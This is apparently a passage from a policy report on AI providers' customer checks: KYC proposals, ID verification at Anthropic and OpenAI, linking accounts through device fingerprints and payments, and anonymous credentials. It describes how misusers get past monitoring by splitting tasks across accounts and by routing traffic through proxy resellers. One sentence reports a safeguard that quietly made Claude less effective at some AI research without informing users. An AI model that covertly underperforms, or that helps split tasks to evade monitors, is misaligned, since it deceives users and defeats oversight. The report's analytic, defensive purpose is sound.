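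Some parts of KYC transfer to AI better than others. Identifying and verifying people is the easiest part, because specialist companies already do it for banks and will do it for anyone. Monitoring also transfers, and an AI provider has much more information than a bank, since it holds the text of customers' requests and not just amounts and dates. Reporting hardly transfers. When two banks each report part of a scheme, FinCEN can combine the reports. AI companies have no general equivalent, so someone with one verified account at each of two providers can still split a task between them.

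### Proposals for cloud customers

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, distinguishes two kinds of customer checks for AI. Cloud companies could check the developers who rent their computers, and AI companies could check the people who use their models. Almost all US legislative work has been about the cloud, so it would not require anyone to check chatbot users. But it has produced the most detailed thinking about how customer checks might work, and some of the problems are the same.

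Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was an early supporter of the idea. Egan and Heim developed it for customers who rent enough computing power to train a leading AI model. Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the hours billed to calculate how many operations a customer has bought, without looking at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggested setting the threshold at about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of projects would have crossed it in 2023. For customers above the threshold, the cloud company would record their directors and beneficial owners, check them against official registers, and tell the government about any customers who fit a high-risk profile, for example because the source of their money is unknown.

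Egan and Heim expected customers to try structuring here as well, by dividing a large project into pieces below the threshold. They wanted cloud companies to look for single customers posing as several and to share information about them. Computation adds up as money does, so the banking analogy fits training a model better than using one. Egan and Heim did not try to cover misuse of finished models, and they acknowledged that their scheme would miss some smaller models with dangerous uses in biology and chemistry.

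The US Commerce Department published a wider proposal in January 2024, based on two executive orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to verify all their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who train large models that could be used for hacking. The department argued that hackers could drop one rented server and quickly move to another, and that some resellers did not keep track of who their customers were.

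When the U.S. Department of Commerce first asked for comments in 2021, respondents generally supported verification, but some said it would be ineffective because malicious actors could get round identity checks, and others worried about cost. Respondents also reported that cloud companies had no common practice for new customers, although most required an email address and a payment method. Under the proposed rule, a company that could not verify a customer could refuse the account, restrict it while still trying to verify them, close it or watch it more closely, according to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule*. A company could also apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it had a good enough programme for deterring abuse.

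The proposal has not become law. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected final rules by the end of that year, but none came, and President Trump revoked the second of the two executive orders in January 2025. In spring 2026, *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a contribution to Issues in Science and Technology by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, noted that cloud companies still had no binding duty to verify their customers.

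Congress has since approached the matter through export controls, because Chinese companies can rent chips that they are not allowed to buy. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department restrict remote access to controlled chips and leaves the details to later regulations. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that the Senate had still not voted on it at the end of July. A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, appeared in June, and *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes it as allowing cloud companies to report suspected misuse voluntarily.

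### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Both companies already verify some users voluntarily. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may check users' identity when they try to use certain capabilities, as part of "routine platform integrity checks", or under other safety and compliance measures. Users need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. Another company, Persona, carries out the check and keeps the images. Anthropic decides how long Persona may hold them and can view them through Persona's system, for example when someone appeals, but says it does not copy them to its own systems.

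Anthropic's privacy policy has covered these checks since 8 July 2026. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says the changes apply to personal accounts (Free, Pro and Max) and not to business plans or the developer platform. CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users* says Anthropic may collect data including identity documents and the numbers on them, photographs or videos of the user, and facial geometry templates, which are numerical descriptions of a face. Anthropic has not explained in any detail what triggers a check. It has a reason not to, since attackers would read the explanation too, but without one outsiders can't tell whether the checks fall on the right people.

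In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations that use its API for identity documents in return for access to its most advanced models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that one document could verify one organisation every 90 days. By August 2026 the rule was stricter. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says that a person can verify only one account or organisation, with no mention of 90 days, and that anyone who tries to verify more may lose access. Some products also require checks on the business, such as its registration and tax records. An organisation that fails verification keeps the access it already had. OpenAI sometimes asks ordinary users for identity documents too, to confirm that they are eligible to use its services, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that it makes no exceptions for users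 who are asked.

OpenAI's limit of one account per person matters more for catching tasks split across accounts than the identity documents do. Without such a limit, a provider could check every user's passport and still let one person verify ten accounts with the same one. Anthropic's help page includes no such limit, and Anthropic promises there to use verification data only to confirm who someone is. A strict reading of that promise would stop Anthropic from using a passport to link two accounts, though the page also lists preventing abuse as a purpose of the checks. Even with OpenAI's limit, the account of a reseller or large company still mixes many people's requests, because one person verifies the whole organisation.

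### Access for verified experts

Both companies also use identity checks to give some users more access. In February 2026 OpenAI opened a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which security professionals prove who they are and are then refused less often when they do defensive work. Anthropic has a similar programme for security researchers, and OpenAI has offered less restricted models to vetted life-science institutions. Someone testing a hospital's network and someone attacking it may make the same request, and without a check the provider has to either refuse both or help both.

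Such programmes do little by themselves against someone who splits a hacking task into innocent-looking pieces, because the model would answer each piece without verification. If a provider requires verification for every use of its strongest model, as in OpenAI's scheme for organisations, and not only for certain kinds of request, then even the innocent-looking pieces have to come from a verified account.

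### Real names in China

China has come closest to checking everyone. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to collect users' real identity details before providing internet access, phone numbers, messaging or a place to publish. Rules for AI-generated media that took effect in January 2023 also require providers to verify users, for example by phone number or identity card number, before letting them publish. A phone number is usually enough, because Chinese operators register each number to a person with an identity document. A chatbot company can therefore text the user a code and rely on the identity check the operator did years earlier.

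Verifying a phone number is much less bother for the user than photographing a passport. It also lets the authorities connect a person's activity on different services much more easily. It doesn't guarantee one account per person, since people can hold several numbers. A chatbot company that sees only the numbers may assume they belong to different people, even though the phone operator knows they belong to one person.

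### Most users never meet a check

Supporters of verification can point out that few people have to do it when critics object, as they often do, that it treats everybody as a suspect. Anthropic says it limits its checks to a few uses, and The State of AI's *Anthropic Wants Some Claude Users to Prove Who They Are* (2026) reports that they concern a "small subset" of flagged accounts. Organisations that don't pass OpenAI's check keep their existing access, and Egan and Heim's threshold would have exempted almost every cloud customer. A five-minute check that affects few people may seem a small burden for stopping serious crimes, but it is a larger one for someone whose documents leak or whose nationality leads to a suspension.

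An article in Issues in Science and Technology makes a related argument that customer checks at cloud companies are not surveillance, because they would tell the government who the customers are but not what they do with the computers. That is a reasonable point about renting chips. An AI provider that verifies people so that it can remember their requests can't use the same defence, because its purpose is to connect people with what they wrote.

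Replying that most users never face an identity check also weakens the original argument for verification. The memory that Brown and colleagues tested needs every account to belong to a different person, so if only a few accounts are verified, an attacker can use the others. Checking only suspicious accounts would not stop a well-split task, because none of the four accounts with the rent requests would look suspicious enough. Identity checks are more useful after a ban, when they make it harder for the same person to return. Requiring a check for access to a powerful model covers every request to that model, which is a good reason to do so where the danger is hacking or biology. But the swindler can write his letters with an older, weaker model that anyone may use.

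The monitor would get the accounts it needs to detect ordinary fraud only if every user's identity were checked, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires. A universal check would collect identity details from hundreds of millions of people, and based on the precision figures from the 2025 test, the monitor would still be wrong about most of the people it flagged.

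## The case for inferring links from device, network and payment signals

The rent swindler can open four accounts with four email addresses and still use one laptop, one broadband connection and one bank card for all of them. The provider already receives traces of all three because it runs the service and collects the payments. Some people think these traces are often enough to show that the four accounts have one owner. The provider could then review his requests together, with a memory like the one Brown and colleagues tested, without asking anyone for a passport.

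The techniques are not new. *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (Berke, Bacis et al., 2024) cites a finding that more than a third of the 500 most popular US websites fingerprint their visitors' browsers. The difficulty for the provider is telling whether two accounts share a signal because one person owns both or because their owners work in the same building.

### How many bits single out a device

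*How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (2010) gave the first large measurement of how recognisable browsers are. Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, set up a website that read eight things from each visitor's browser, including its version, time zone, screen size and installed fonts. He measured this information in bits, each of which halves the number of devices that could have sent the request. A feature shared by a fraction p of devices carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a setting found on half of all devices carries one bit and a screen size found on one device in 1,024 carries ten.

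If a fingerprint carries b bits and a service has N users, about N/2ᵇ other users will match it by coincidence. With 20 bits and 100 million users, that is about 95 people. Singling out one user takes log₂(100,000,000) ≈ 26.6 bits, or 27 in practice. At 27 bits, the expected number of coincidental matches is still about 0.75, so a user has a roughly even chance of matching somebody else. Bringing that chance below 1% takes about 34 bits.

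A provider rarely has to search all its users, though. If it knows that two accounts used the same home connection, a few bits of identifying information may be enough to tell a scammer's laptop from a flatmate's. Eckersley estimated that 15 to 20 bits would almost always single out a browser if a website knew its network address, or even just which network it was on.

Adding up the bits of separate features usually gives too high a total. Berke and colleagues found that the user agent (the text in which a browser states its version and operating system) carried 4.6 bits on average in their data, and the platform setting 2.1. The platform is mostly the operating system again, so the two together carry much less than 6.7. Bacis, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Web Fingerprinting Risk*, corrected for this with the following bound:

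H(X₁, …, Xₖ) ≤ Σ H(Xᵢ) − Σ I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ)

H is entropy, the average number of bits a feature carries across all users. I is mutual information, the number of bits two features have in common. The second sum runs over pairs of features joined in a tree, a network without loops, so that it doesn't subtract the same overlap twice. If language carries 2 bits, keyboard layout carries 1.5, and they have 1 bit in common, the pair carries 2.5 bits, not 3.5.

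### What the measurements show

Eckersley reported that browser fingerprints carry an average of at least 18.1 bits of identifying information, but the share of unique fingerprints has varied widely between studies. *Hiding in the Crowd*, by Bacis and colleagues at Google, summarises the four large studies up to 2021, including Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry (2018). Berke and colleagues later surveyed paid participants in the US. For the newest measurement, *What Browsers Do in the Shaders*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) had volunteers' browsers run small graphics calculations through WebGPU, which gives web pages access to the graphics processor.

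| Sample | Size | Share unique |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors to Eckersley's test site, 2010 | 470,161 | 83.6% |
| Visitors to a similar test site, 2016 | over 118,000 | 89.4% |
| Visitors to a French website, 2018 | over 2 million | 33.6% |
| Visitors to the same French website, 2021 | over 4 million | 81% |
| US survey participants, 2023 | 8,400 | about 60% |
| Volunteers in the WebGPU study, 2026 | 1,095 | 100% |

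The two French figures differ partly because the later study collected 216 attributes and the earlier one 17. Uniqueness also depends on how many users are compared. A sample of 1,095 can show at most about ten bits of identifying information, because log₂(1,095) is 10.1, and ten bits would leave almost 100,000 matches among 100 million users. The WebGPU signatures may carry many more bits, but the sample is too small to tell. Browsers also reveal less than they used to. The list of installed plugins was Eckersley's most informative feature, and Chromium-based browsers now return a fixed list.

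A fingerprint also has to last for a provider to recognise a returning device. Among 8,833 people who came back to Eckersley's site after more than a day, 37.4% had a changed fingerprint. Berke and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which half of fingerprints changed within five days and 80% within ten. Yet the 2021 French study found that more than 90% of attributes stayed the same after six months. These results are compatible because one browser update changes the fingerprint as a whole but leaves most of its attributes the same. Santos-Grueiro likewise found that signatures often failed to match exactly on a later visit, although some components were stable within a run.

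Device fingerprints change, so a provider does better to compare them feature by feature and tolerate small differences. Eckersley used a simple rule to guess which old fingerprint a new one had developed from, and 99.1% of the guesses were right. Disguising a browser can also make it stand out. Eckersley found 378 browsers that identified themselves as iPhones but had Flash, a plugin that iPhones did not support.

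All these studies concern browsers, and much AI use doesn't go through one. A business customer's server calling the API has no screen or fonts to measure, which leaves the network address, the software version and the key. AI agents that use a browser for their owners are another problem. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) had seven such agents book flights, shop and post on forums on a test website, with about 1,000 runs each, and compared them with 56 students. Several agents had the same browser fingerprint, so device features separated them poorly. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements separated the agents from people and from each other, but might not separate two customers who use the same agent.

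### Combining weak signals into a score

AI providers don't publish their rules for combining signals. Statisticians have had a standard method for deciding whether two records concern the same person since Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter's *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). For each signal, let m be the probability that two accounts match if one actor owns both, and u the probability that they match if they belong to strangers. A match adds log₂(m/u) to the pair's score, and a mismatch adds log₂((1−m)/(1−u)), which is negative whenever m is larger than u.

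Suppose the swindler has one other account among his provider's 100 million. Before any signals are considered, the odds that a randomly chosen account is his are about one in 100 million, or 26.6 bits against. Now suppose that two accounts with the same owner share a device fingerprint half the time, and two accounts with different owners share one in 65,536 cases. A matching fingerprint then adds 15 bits of evidence for a common owner. If accounts with the same owner also share a network address half the time, and accounts with different owners do so about one time in a million, a matching address adds another 19 bits. Together, the two matches provide 34 bits, which makes the odds about 170 to 1 that the swindler owns both accounts.

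A mismatch on either signal would subtract only about one bit, because many people own two devices or connect from two places. So the swindler gains little by changing one signal if he forgets to change the other.

Adding the bits from the two signals is valid only if the signals are independent among different people, and in an office they often aren't. If a company gives its staff identical computers behind one address, any two colleagues who match on the address will also match on the fingerprint. The fingerprint then adds no evidence, the total falls to 19 bits, and the odds become about 190 to 1 against a common owner. A provider that adds the full 15 bits anyway will treat colleagues as one person. Eckersley found signs of several identical machines behind one firewall at 2,585 addresses, 3.5% of those where he had seen more than one fingerprint or cookie.

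### How chains merge strangers

After scoring pairs of accounts, the program has to group the accounts. The simplest rule links every pair that scores above a threshold and treats all accounts connected by a chain of links as one actor. This rule groups all three accounts of a scammer whose first account shares a card with the second and whose second shares a laptop with the third.

The same rule can also link people who have never met. For example, a student might use the same kind of computer as a classmate on the campus network. The classmate pays for her account with her mother's card. Her mother uses a VPN, a service that sends many customers' traffic through the same few addresses, and the swindler uses the same VPN. If the provider bans the whole group, the student loses his account because of the swindler's letters to tenants in another city.

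Errors like this grow quickly with the number of accounts. Suppose the program wrongly links one pair of strangers in ten million. With 100 million accounts, each account then has about ten false links. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed around 1960 that a random network develops one giant connected group once its members have more than one link each on average. At ten links, the program would attribute nearly every account to the same actor. Avoiding this requires fewer than one false link per 100 million pairs of strangers. In practice, false links tend to stay within a campus or an office, which limits the spread, though VPNs and mobile networks connect these clusters.

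To limit the effect of false links, a provider can give little weight to an address or card that many accounts use, or add an account to a group only if it matches most of the members. It can also use a link only as a reason to read the accounts' requests together, and act on what the requests contain. But stricter linking rules miss more accounts that do belong to the same actor. If his first and second accounts share one signal, and his second and third share a different one, a rule that requires a match with most of the group would leave out the third.

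Even when every link is correct, linking accounts doesn't separate a reseller's customers from one another. The login company Okta describes a service called Poison Claude, which had 872 active users when a configuration mistake exposed the number. Its operator routes their requests through a pool of accounts. A perfect linking program would trace the pool to one operator, but the monitor would still face a mixture of strangers' requests, as it would if the reseller used a single account. Anthropic reports a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests to make detection harder.

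Network addresses are useful against careless bulk operators. An AI video company that Okta studied received more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 addresses, an average of over 400 each. More careful operators use residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary household connections. Okta warns that blocking these addresses is risky because they may have no record of abuse.

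### Finding fake accounts by their friends

Researchers have also looked for Sybil accounts on social networks by examining the links between users. An attacker can create any number of fake accounts and make them friends with each other, but has to persuade real people to accept them, so there should be few links between the fake accounts and the real ones.

SybilGuard, which Haifeng Yu and colleagues published in 2006, relies on fake accounts having few friendship links to real users. Each account traces a path along friendship links, following fixed random choices, and accepts another account if their paths cross. Honest accounts' paths tend to cross, but a path that starts among the fakes rarely reaches real users. The number of fakes an honest account accepts therefore depends on the number of links between fakes and real users, not on how many fakes the attacker creates.

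SybilRank, published by Qiang Cao and colleagues in 2012, ranks every account by how likely it is to be fake. It first gives a fixed amount of trust to some accounts that staff know to be genuine. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. The program stops after a number of rounds proportional to log n, where n is the number of accounts, before the trust has had time to spread across the few friendships between genuine and fake accounts. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that accounts don't rank higher just for having more friends. The Spanish social network Tuenti checked accounts at the bottom of the ranking and found that about 90% of the 200,000 most suspicious were fake, compared with about 5% of those it checked after users' complaints.

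Methods that identify fake accounts by their few links to genuine users fit AI services badly because chatbot users don't befriend each other. An honest person's account normally has no links at all, so having few links is no sign of a fake. A provider could build a network out of shared cards and devices, but those links suggest a common owner rather than one user vouching for another. Invitations to a company workspace come closer to friendship, but a reseller can invite anyone. Even on social networks, fake accounts don't reliably have few links to genuine users. Zhi Yang and colleagues found in 2011 that most fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, had no links to each other and had made friends with real users.

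### Anthropic's hidden marker

Anthropic has the best-documented record of linking accounts by their signals. In the distillation cases it matched IP addresses, payments and metadata, and other companies that had seen the same actors confirmed some of its conclusions. It also says it has built "behavioral fingerprinting systems" and tools that look for coordination across large numbers of accounts. But the evidence mostly concerns very large operations, and an operator with thousands of accounts has many more chances to reuse a card or an address by mistake than a swindler with four.

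A smaller measure became controversial in the summer of 2026. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* describes a check that Anthropic added in Claude Code 2.1.91, released on 2 April. If the user's requests went through a proxy, the program checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, and whether the proxy's address contained Chinese domains or the names of Chinese AI labs. It then recorded the result by changing the date format and replacing the apostrophe with a nearly identical character in the sentence that gives the model today's date. Anthropic could read this marker, but users could not see it and were not told about it in the release notes.

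After a Reddit user made the check public, Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote on X that it was "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had since introduced stronger measures, had meant to remove the check for a while, and would do so in the next day's release. On 7 July, Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic had acknowledged the code and moved quickly to remove it, but had not published a detailed explanation. By then Alibaba had told its staff to stop using Anthropic's tools from 10 July, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026).

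The marker carried very little information compared with a device fingerprint. Anthropic could use it to infer that a request probably came through a reseller serving China, but not to identify which accounts had the same operator. It would also have flagged a programmer in Shanghai who was using a proxy for some other reason. As the Reddit user pointed out, a skilled attacker could easily avoid it.

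### What the law allows

The EU's ePrivacy Directive, the law behind cookie banners, requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or reads it from there. Consent isn't required for storage or access needed to transmit a message, or strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. European data protection authorities said in 2014 that the rule covers device fingerprinting, and their joint board again interpreted the rule broadly in guidelines finalised in 2024. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a further exception for keeping a service secure.

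Payment records are different because the provider doesn't read them from the device. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how the provider uses them, and how it uses any fingerprint it has already collected. It allows a provider to rely on its legitimate interests instead of consent, and its preamble gives fraud prevention as an example of such an interest. A provider in the EU therefore has a stronger legal case for comparing cards than for running a script to read graphics settings.

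Britain has a similar rule on access to devices. In December 2024 Google announced that it would no longer prohibit advertisers who use its products from fingerprinting people. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, called the change "irresponsible". It argued that fingerprinting is not a fair way to track people because it reduces their control over their information, and that businesses would still have to obtain consent where the law requires it. Parliament has since made some room for security uses in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which includes preventing or detecting fraud, in connection with a service the user requested, among its examples of what can be strictly necessary.

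Accounts opened with stolen cards fit that wording easily. It is less clear that someone who splits a hacking task between two accounts he has paid for is defrauding the provider, even if he is breaking its terms. The rules on devices apply to installed programs as well as web pages. The campaigner behind the blog That Privacy Guy accuses Anthropic of breaching the ePrivacy Directive by installing browser-integration files without asking. The accusation is not a ruling, but a programming tool that reads a computer's time zone to flag its user raises a similar question.

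### Is secret linkage worse than an open check?

Someone asked to photograph their passport knows about the check, so they can refuse and use another service, or object if the check goes wrong. They have none of these options when a provider silently compares their device with other people's, and Bacis and colleagues note that users can't easily disable or reset a fingerprint as they can a cookie. The burden is also unequal, since Berke and colleagues found that fingerprints more readily single out people on lower incomes. They also found that browser attributes can reveal something about a person's age, gender, income and race. On this view, linkage seems gentler than an identity check but is worse in one important respect, because it affects everyone and only the provider knows about it. The Reddit user called the Claude Code marker "a fundamental violation of user trust", and the tool's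 access to people's files made the secrecy more alarming.

Supporters can reply that linkage doesn't have to be secret. A provider could tell users that it compares accounts by device, address and card, state how long it keeps the results, and offer an appeal without publishing its thresholds. Some signals would remain more useful than others after disclosure. An attacker who learns about a time-zone check can change the setting in seconds, whereas getting another card or connection takes money or effort. Signals that work only in secret are therefore the easiest to give up. In a separate case, Anthropic retreated from secrecy about a safeguard that made Claude less effective at some AI research without informing the user. As Simon Willison noted on his blog, the company told WIRED that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible.

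Identity checks can be opaque too. Anthropic, for example, doesn't explain in detail what triggers its checks. But disclosure matters more for linkage, because only the user can explain its most common mistakes. A student whose account is suspended can't point out that hundreds of people share her campus network address unless she knows that the provider compares addresses.

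## The case for anonymous credentials that limit each person to one account

A provider that compares devices and payment cards may mistake two classmates for one person, and a provider that checks passports collects names it may not need. Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on credentials that could avoid both problems. A person proves their identity once to one organisation, and can then show any service that they hold its credential without revealing who they are. If the organisation gives each person only one credential, a provider could limit everybody to one account without learning any names.

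*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's economic argument for limiting each person to one pseudonym. When people can drop one pseudonym and pick up another, everyone has to distrust newcomers, which is inefficient. Free pseudonyms that can't be replaced would avoid this, and Friedman and Resnick showed how to make them with standard cryptography.

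### From a signature to a pseudonym

If the organisation, usually called the issuer, signed a numbered certificate for each person it had checked, it could record who received which number, and any two services that saw the number could match their records. A blind signature, which David Chaum devised in the early 1980s for electronic payments, hides the number from the issuer. In the version based on RSA, a common encryption method, the issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. Its signature on a number m is mᵈ mod n, the remainder after dividing mᵈ by n. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e mod n, which gives m again.

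1. The holder picks a random m to be signed and a random r to disguise it, and sends the issuer m·rᵉ mod n.
2. The issuer signs what it receives. Because (m·rᵉ)ᵈ mod n equals mᵈ·r mod n, the result is the signature on m, multiplied by r.
3. The holder divides by r and keeps the signature.

With toy numbers, let n = 33, e = 3, d = 7, m = 5 and r = 2. The holder computes 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends the issuer the remainder, 7. The issuer returns 7⁷ mod 33, which is 28. The holder divides this by r to get 14. A service can check that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The issuer has seen 7 and 28 but never 5 or 14, so it can't recognise them later.

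A service has to remember which token numbers people have already used, or they could reuse one token indefinitely. Each holder therefore needs a batch of tokens, and two tokens from the same batch look unrelated.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, makes a credential reusable. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) sketches one way to do this. The issuer keeps a list of public keys and lets each person it has checked add one. Only that person knows the matching private key. To sign up for a service, they prove that they know the private key for one of the keys on the list, without revealing which one.

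So far, a banned user could come back and prove the same thing again. To prevent this, the holder also sends a scoped pseudonym:

N = PRF(secret, service, period)

A pseudorandom function (PRF) always gives the same output for the same inputs, but the output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the secret. The period might be the current year. The zero-knowledge proof also shows that N was computed correctly from the secret behind a listed key, so the holder can't make up a number. Cryptographers often call N a nullifier.

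Suppose the rent swindler signs up at service A, where his pseudonym for the year is 8C41 (real ones are much longer). A bans him over the letters. He returns with a new email address, a borrowed laptop and a different card, but the inputs to the function haven't changed, so his software can only produce 8C41 again, which A finds on its ban list and rejects. At service B, the same credential gives E07B. If A and B compare records, they have no more reason to connect 8C41 with E07B than any other pair. The issuer can't connect either pseudonym with his name, because it never had his secret.

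If the period is a year, the swindler gets a new pseudonym on 1 January, and service A can no longer enforce its ban or link him to his history. A service can leave the period out, but then anyone who obtains its records can see all the requests each person has ever made to it, linked by one pseudonym.

### Tokens that leave no history

Some anonymous credentials give the service no pseudonym. The best established is Privacy Pass. Mozilla's *PACT* (2026) traces it to a 2018 effort to show fewer Cloudflare puzzles to users of Tor, a network that hides people's internet addresses. Someone who solves a puzzle receives a batch of tokens to spend on other sites. Even if the puzzle company and the sites pool their records, they can't trace a token to a person. Apple uses the protocol for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone, and Kagi uses it for private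 web search.

Tokens like these limit volume, so a person who gets ten a day can't send a thousand requests that day. But the swindler needs only four requests, and each arrives with a valid token that can't be linked to the other three. The provider can connect the requests only by comparing their content, just as if he had opened four accounts.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes this trade-off for programs that visit websites. Its design lets a site limit how many requests each program makes and admit only programs that meet certain conditions. The site can't keep a deny list or audit a particular program's behaviour, and Rescorla and Barnes warn that patterns of misuse "become harder to detect". A program uses a scoped pseudonym only to collect its allowance from a site, once per time window. The site can therefore tell that no program has collected two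 allowances in the same window, but it can't link the requests that follow, as long as they stay within the allowance.

The April version of this design relied on anonymous rate-limited credentials, or ARC. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) defines these as credentials that someone can present a fixed number of times, with no way to link one presentation to another. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, was developing them. According to the history published with *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), the group stopped on 22 July 2026 because it had not found an attractive version whose unlinkability would withstand quantum computers, and it decided to work on alternatives. The concern is reasonable for AI services, since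 someone could store today's traffic and link it years later with a quantum computer.

PACT, which Mozilla began to sketch with Cloudflare, Chrome and others in May 2026, would add a way for sites to exclude people. A site that already knows the user, such as a VPN company with a paying subscriber, vouches for them. The browser exchanges this endorsement for a credential containing a hidden counter. Other sites can check that the counter is above some threshold and raise or lower it, but they can't see its value or recognise the credential next time. To exclude someone, a site refuses to return an updated credential.

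An AI provider could in principle use such a counter to track suspicion across sessions it can't link, subtracting points for each doubtful request. This might stop someone who keeps sending mildly alarming prompts, but the swindler would lose almost no points for his four requests. A counter also stores no text, so a model can't read the requests together as it could with the thirty-request memory.

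### Paying for model calls without an account

Payment can undo this privacy, because a card has a name on it. In February 2026, *ZK API Usage Credits*, by Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed a way around this for AI models. A user deposits money once into a blockchain program that holds it under fixed rules, then makes many model calls that the provider can't link to the user or to each other.

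The user has a secret key k and registers a scrambled version of it with the deposit D. Calls are numbered i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. With each call, the user proves in zero knowledge that they are on the list of depositors and that

(i + 1) · C_max ≤ D + R

where C_max is the most a call can cost and R is the total refunded so far for calls that cost less. If a call can cost up to 20 cents, a deposit of $100 covers 500 calls. If they actually cost 5 cents each, the refunds come to $75, which covers 375 more.

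To stop anyone from using the same number twice, each call also includes a point on a straight line:

y = k + a·x

Here x is computed from the message, and a is computed from the secret key and the call number. The provider needs two points on the same line to find k. Suppose k = 7 and a = 3. A message with x = 2 gives y = 13. If the user reuses the call number for a message with x = 5, y is 22. The provider can then work out that a = (22 − 13)/(5 − 2) = 3 and k = 13 − 3 × 2 = 7, and with k it can claim the deposit.

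The provider can have a second deposit destroyed if a request breaks its rules, for example by asking for instructions to build a weapon. The destruction is recorded publicly. The provider can't keep the money, so it has no financial reason to accuse people falsely.

However, the scheme offers almost no defence against splitting, which is unsurprising given its aim, because the provider judges each request alone and none of the swindler's requests breaks a rule. Nothing limits one person to one deposit. A commenter on the proposal defended unlinkability with the example of someone who asks about a local restaurant in one conversation and how to overthrow the Iranian government in another. If the provider can't link the two conversations, it can't use the restaurant question to work out where the dissident eats.

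Other replies questioned how much privacy the scheme would give. A former Hugging Face engineer pointed out that response lengths and delays might be enough to link a user's calls. He also simulated a revised version of the protocol and showed that the provider could track each user from call to call through their encrypted refund total. The revised design now includes a fix for this. Another reply in the *ZK API Usage Credits* discussion noted that the deposit is a public transaction, so observers may learn that someone is buying private AI services before they have asked anything. Several people doubted there was any demand, and one argued that a long-term user's prompts would identify them anyway.

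| Design | What the provider sees on a later request | Ways to exclude someone | Can it read one person's requests together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass tokens | A valid unspent token | The issuer stops giving them tokens | No |
| Credential with a hidden counter | A credential in good standing | Refuse to update the credential | No |
| Anonymous prepaid calls | Proof of a deposit and an unused call number | Destroy the misuse deposit | No |
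| Scoped pseudonym, shown on each visit | The same number as before | Put the number on a ban list | Yes, within the period |

### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, argue for credentials of the last type. They define a personhood credential by two requirements. First, the issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential and limits the effects of theft or transfer, for example through expiry dates. Second, the holder uses a different pseudonym at each service. The issuer can't trace what the holder does, and services can't match their records, even if they all cooperate.

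To limit each person to one credential, an issuer has to remember whom it has served. Adler and colleagues suggest that it could still keep credentials anonymous by recording that someone has used a particular identity document, but not which credential that person received. The issuer can then refuse a second application but has nothing that would help a service identify the holder.

Their paper is mainly about bots and fake personas. In one scenario, a company that makes video avatars keeps banning people who return with new accounts. With personhood credentials, it could suspend a person's pseudonym and refuse further sign-ups from the same credential. Splitting a task across accounts is a different kind of misuse, but the same limit would keep the swindler's four requests in one account without revealing his name.

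This works only if the provider stores requests under the pseudonym, which is what supporters of unlinkable tokens want to prevent. For the provider, the result is much like an ordinary account with an email address, except that the user can't open a second one. Users benefit because other services can't match the account with theirs, and the credential doesn't add a name to the records. Adler and colleagues note that it doesn't stop a service from recognising people by their browser.

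A service can also set the limit higher than one. Adler and colleagues mention a website that lets each person have three verified accounts, which could remain unlinked. That may suit a forum where people want to keep their hobbies apart from their politics, but at an AI provider it would let someone split a task across three accounts.

The one-account limit is harder to apply to AI agents and business accounts, because one person may run hundreds of agents and a company isn't a person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each human at most one root credential and binding all of their agents to it, so that others can see when several agents have the same owner. Requests from different users would still be mixed together under a company's API key, as they are with identity checks.

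### World ID

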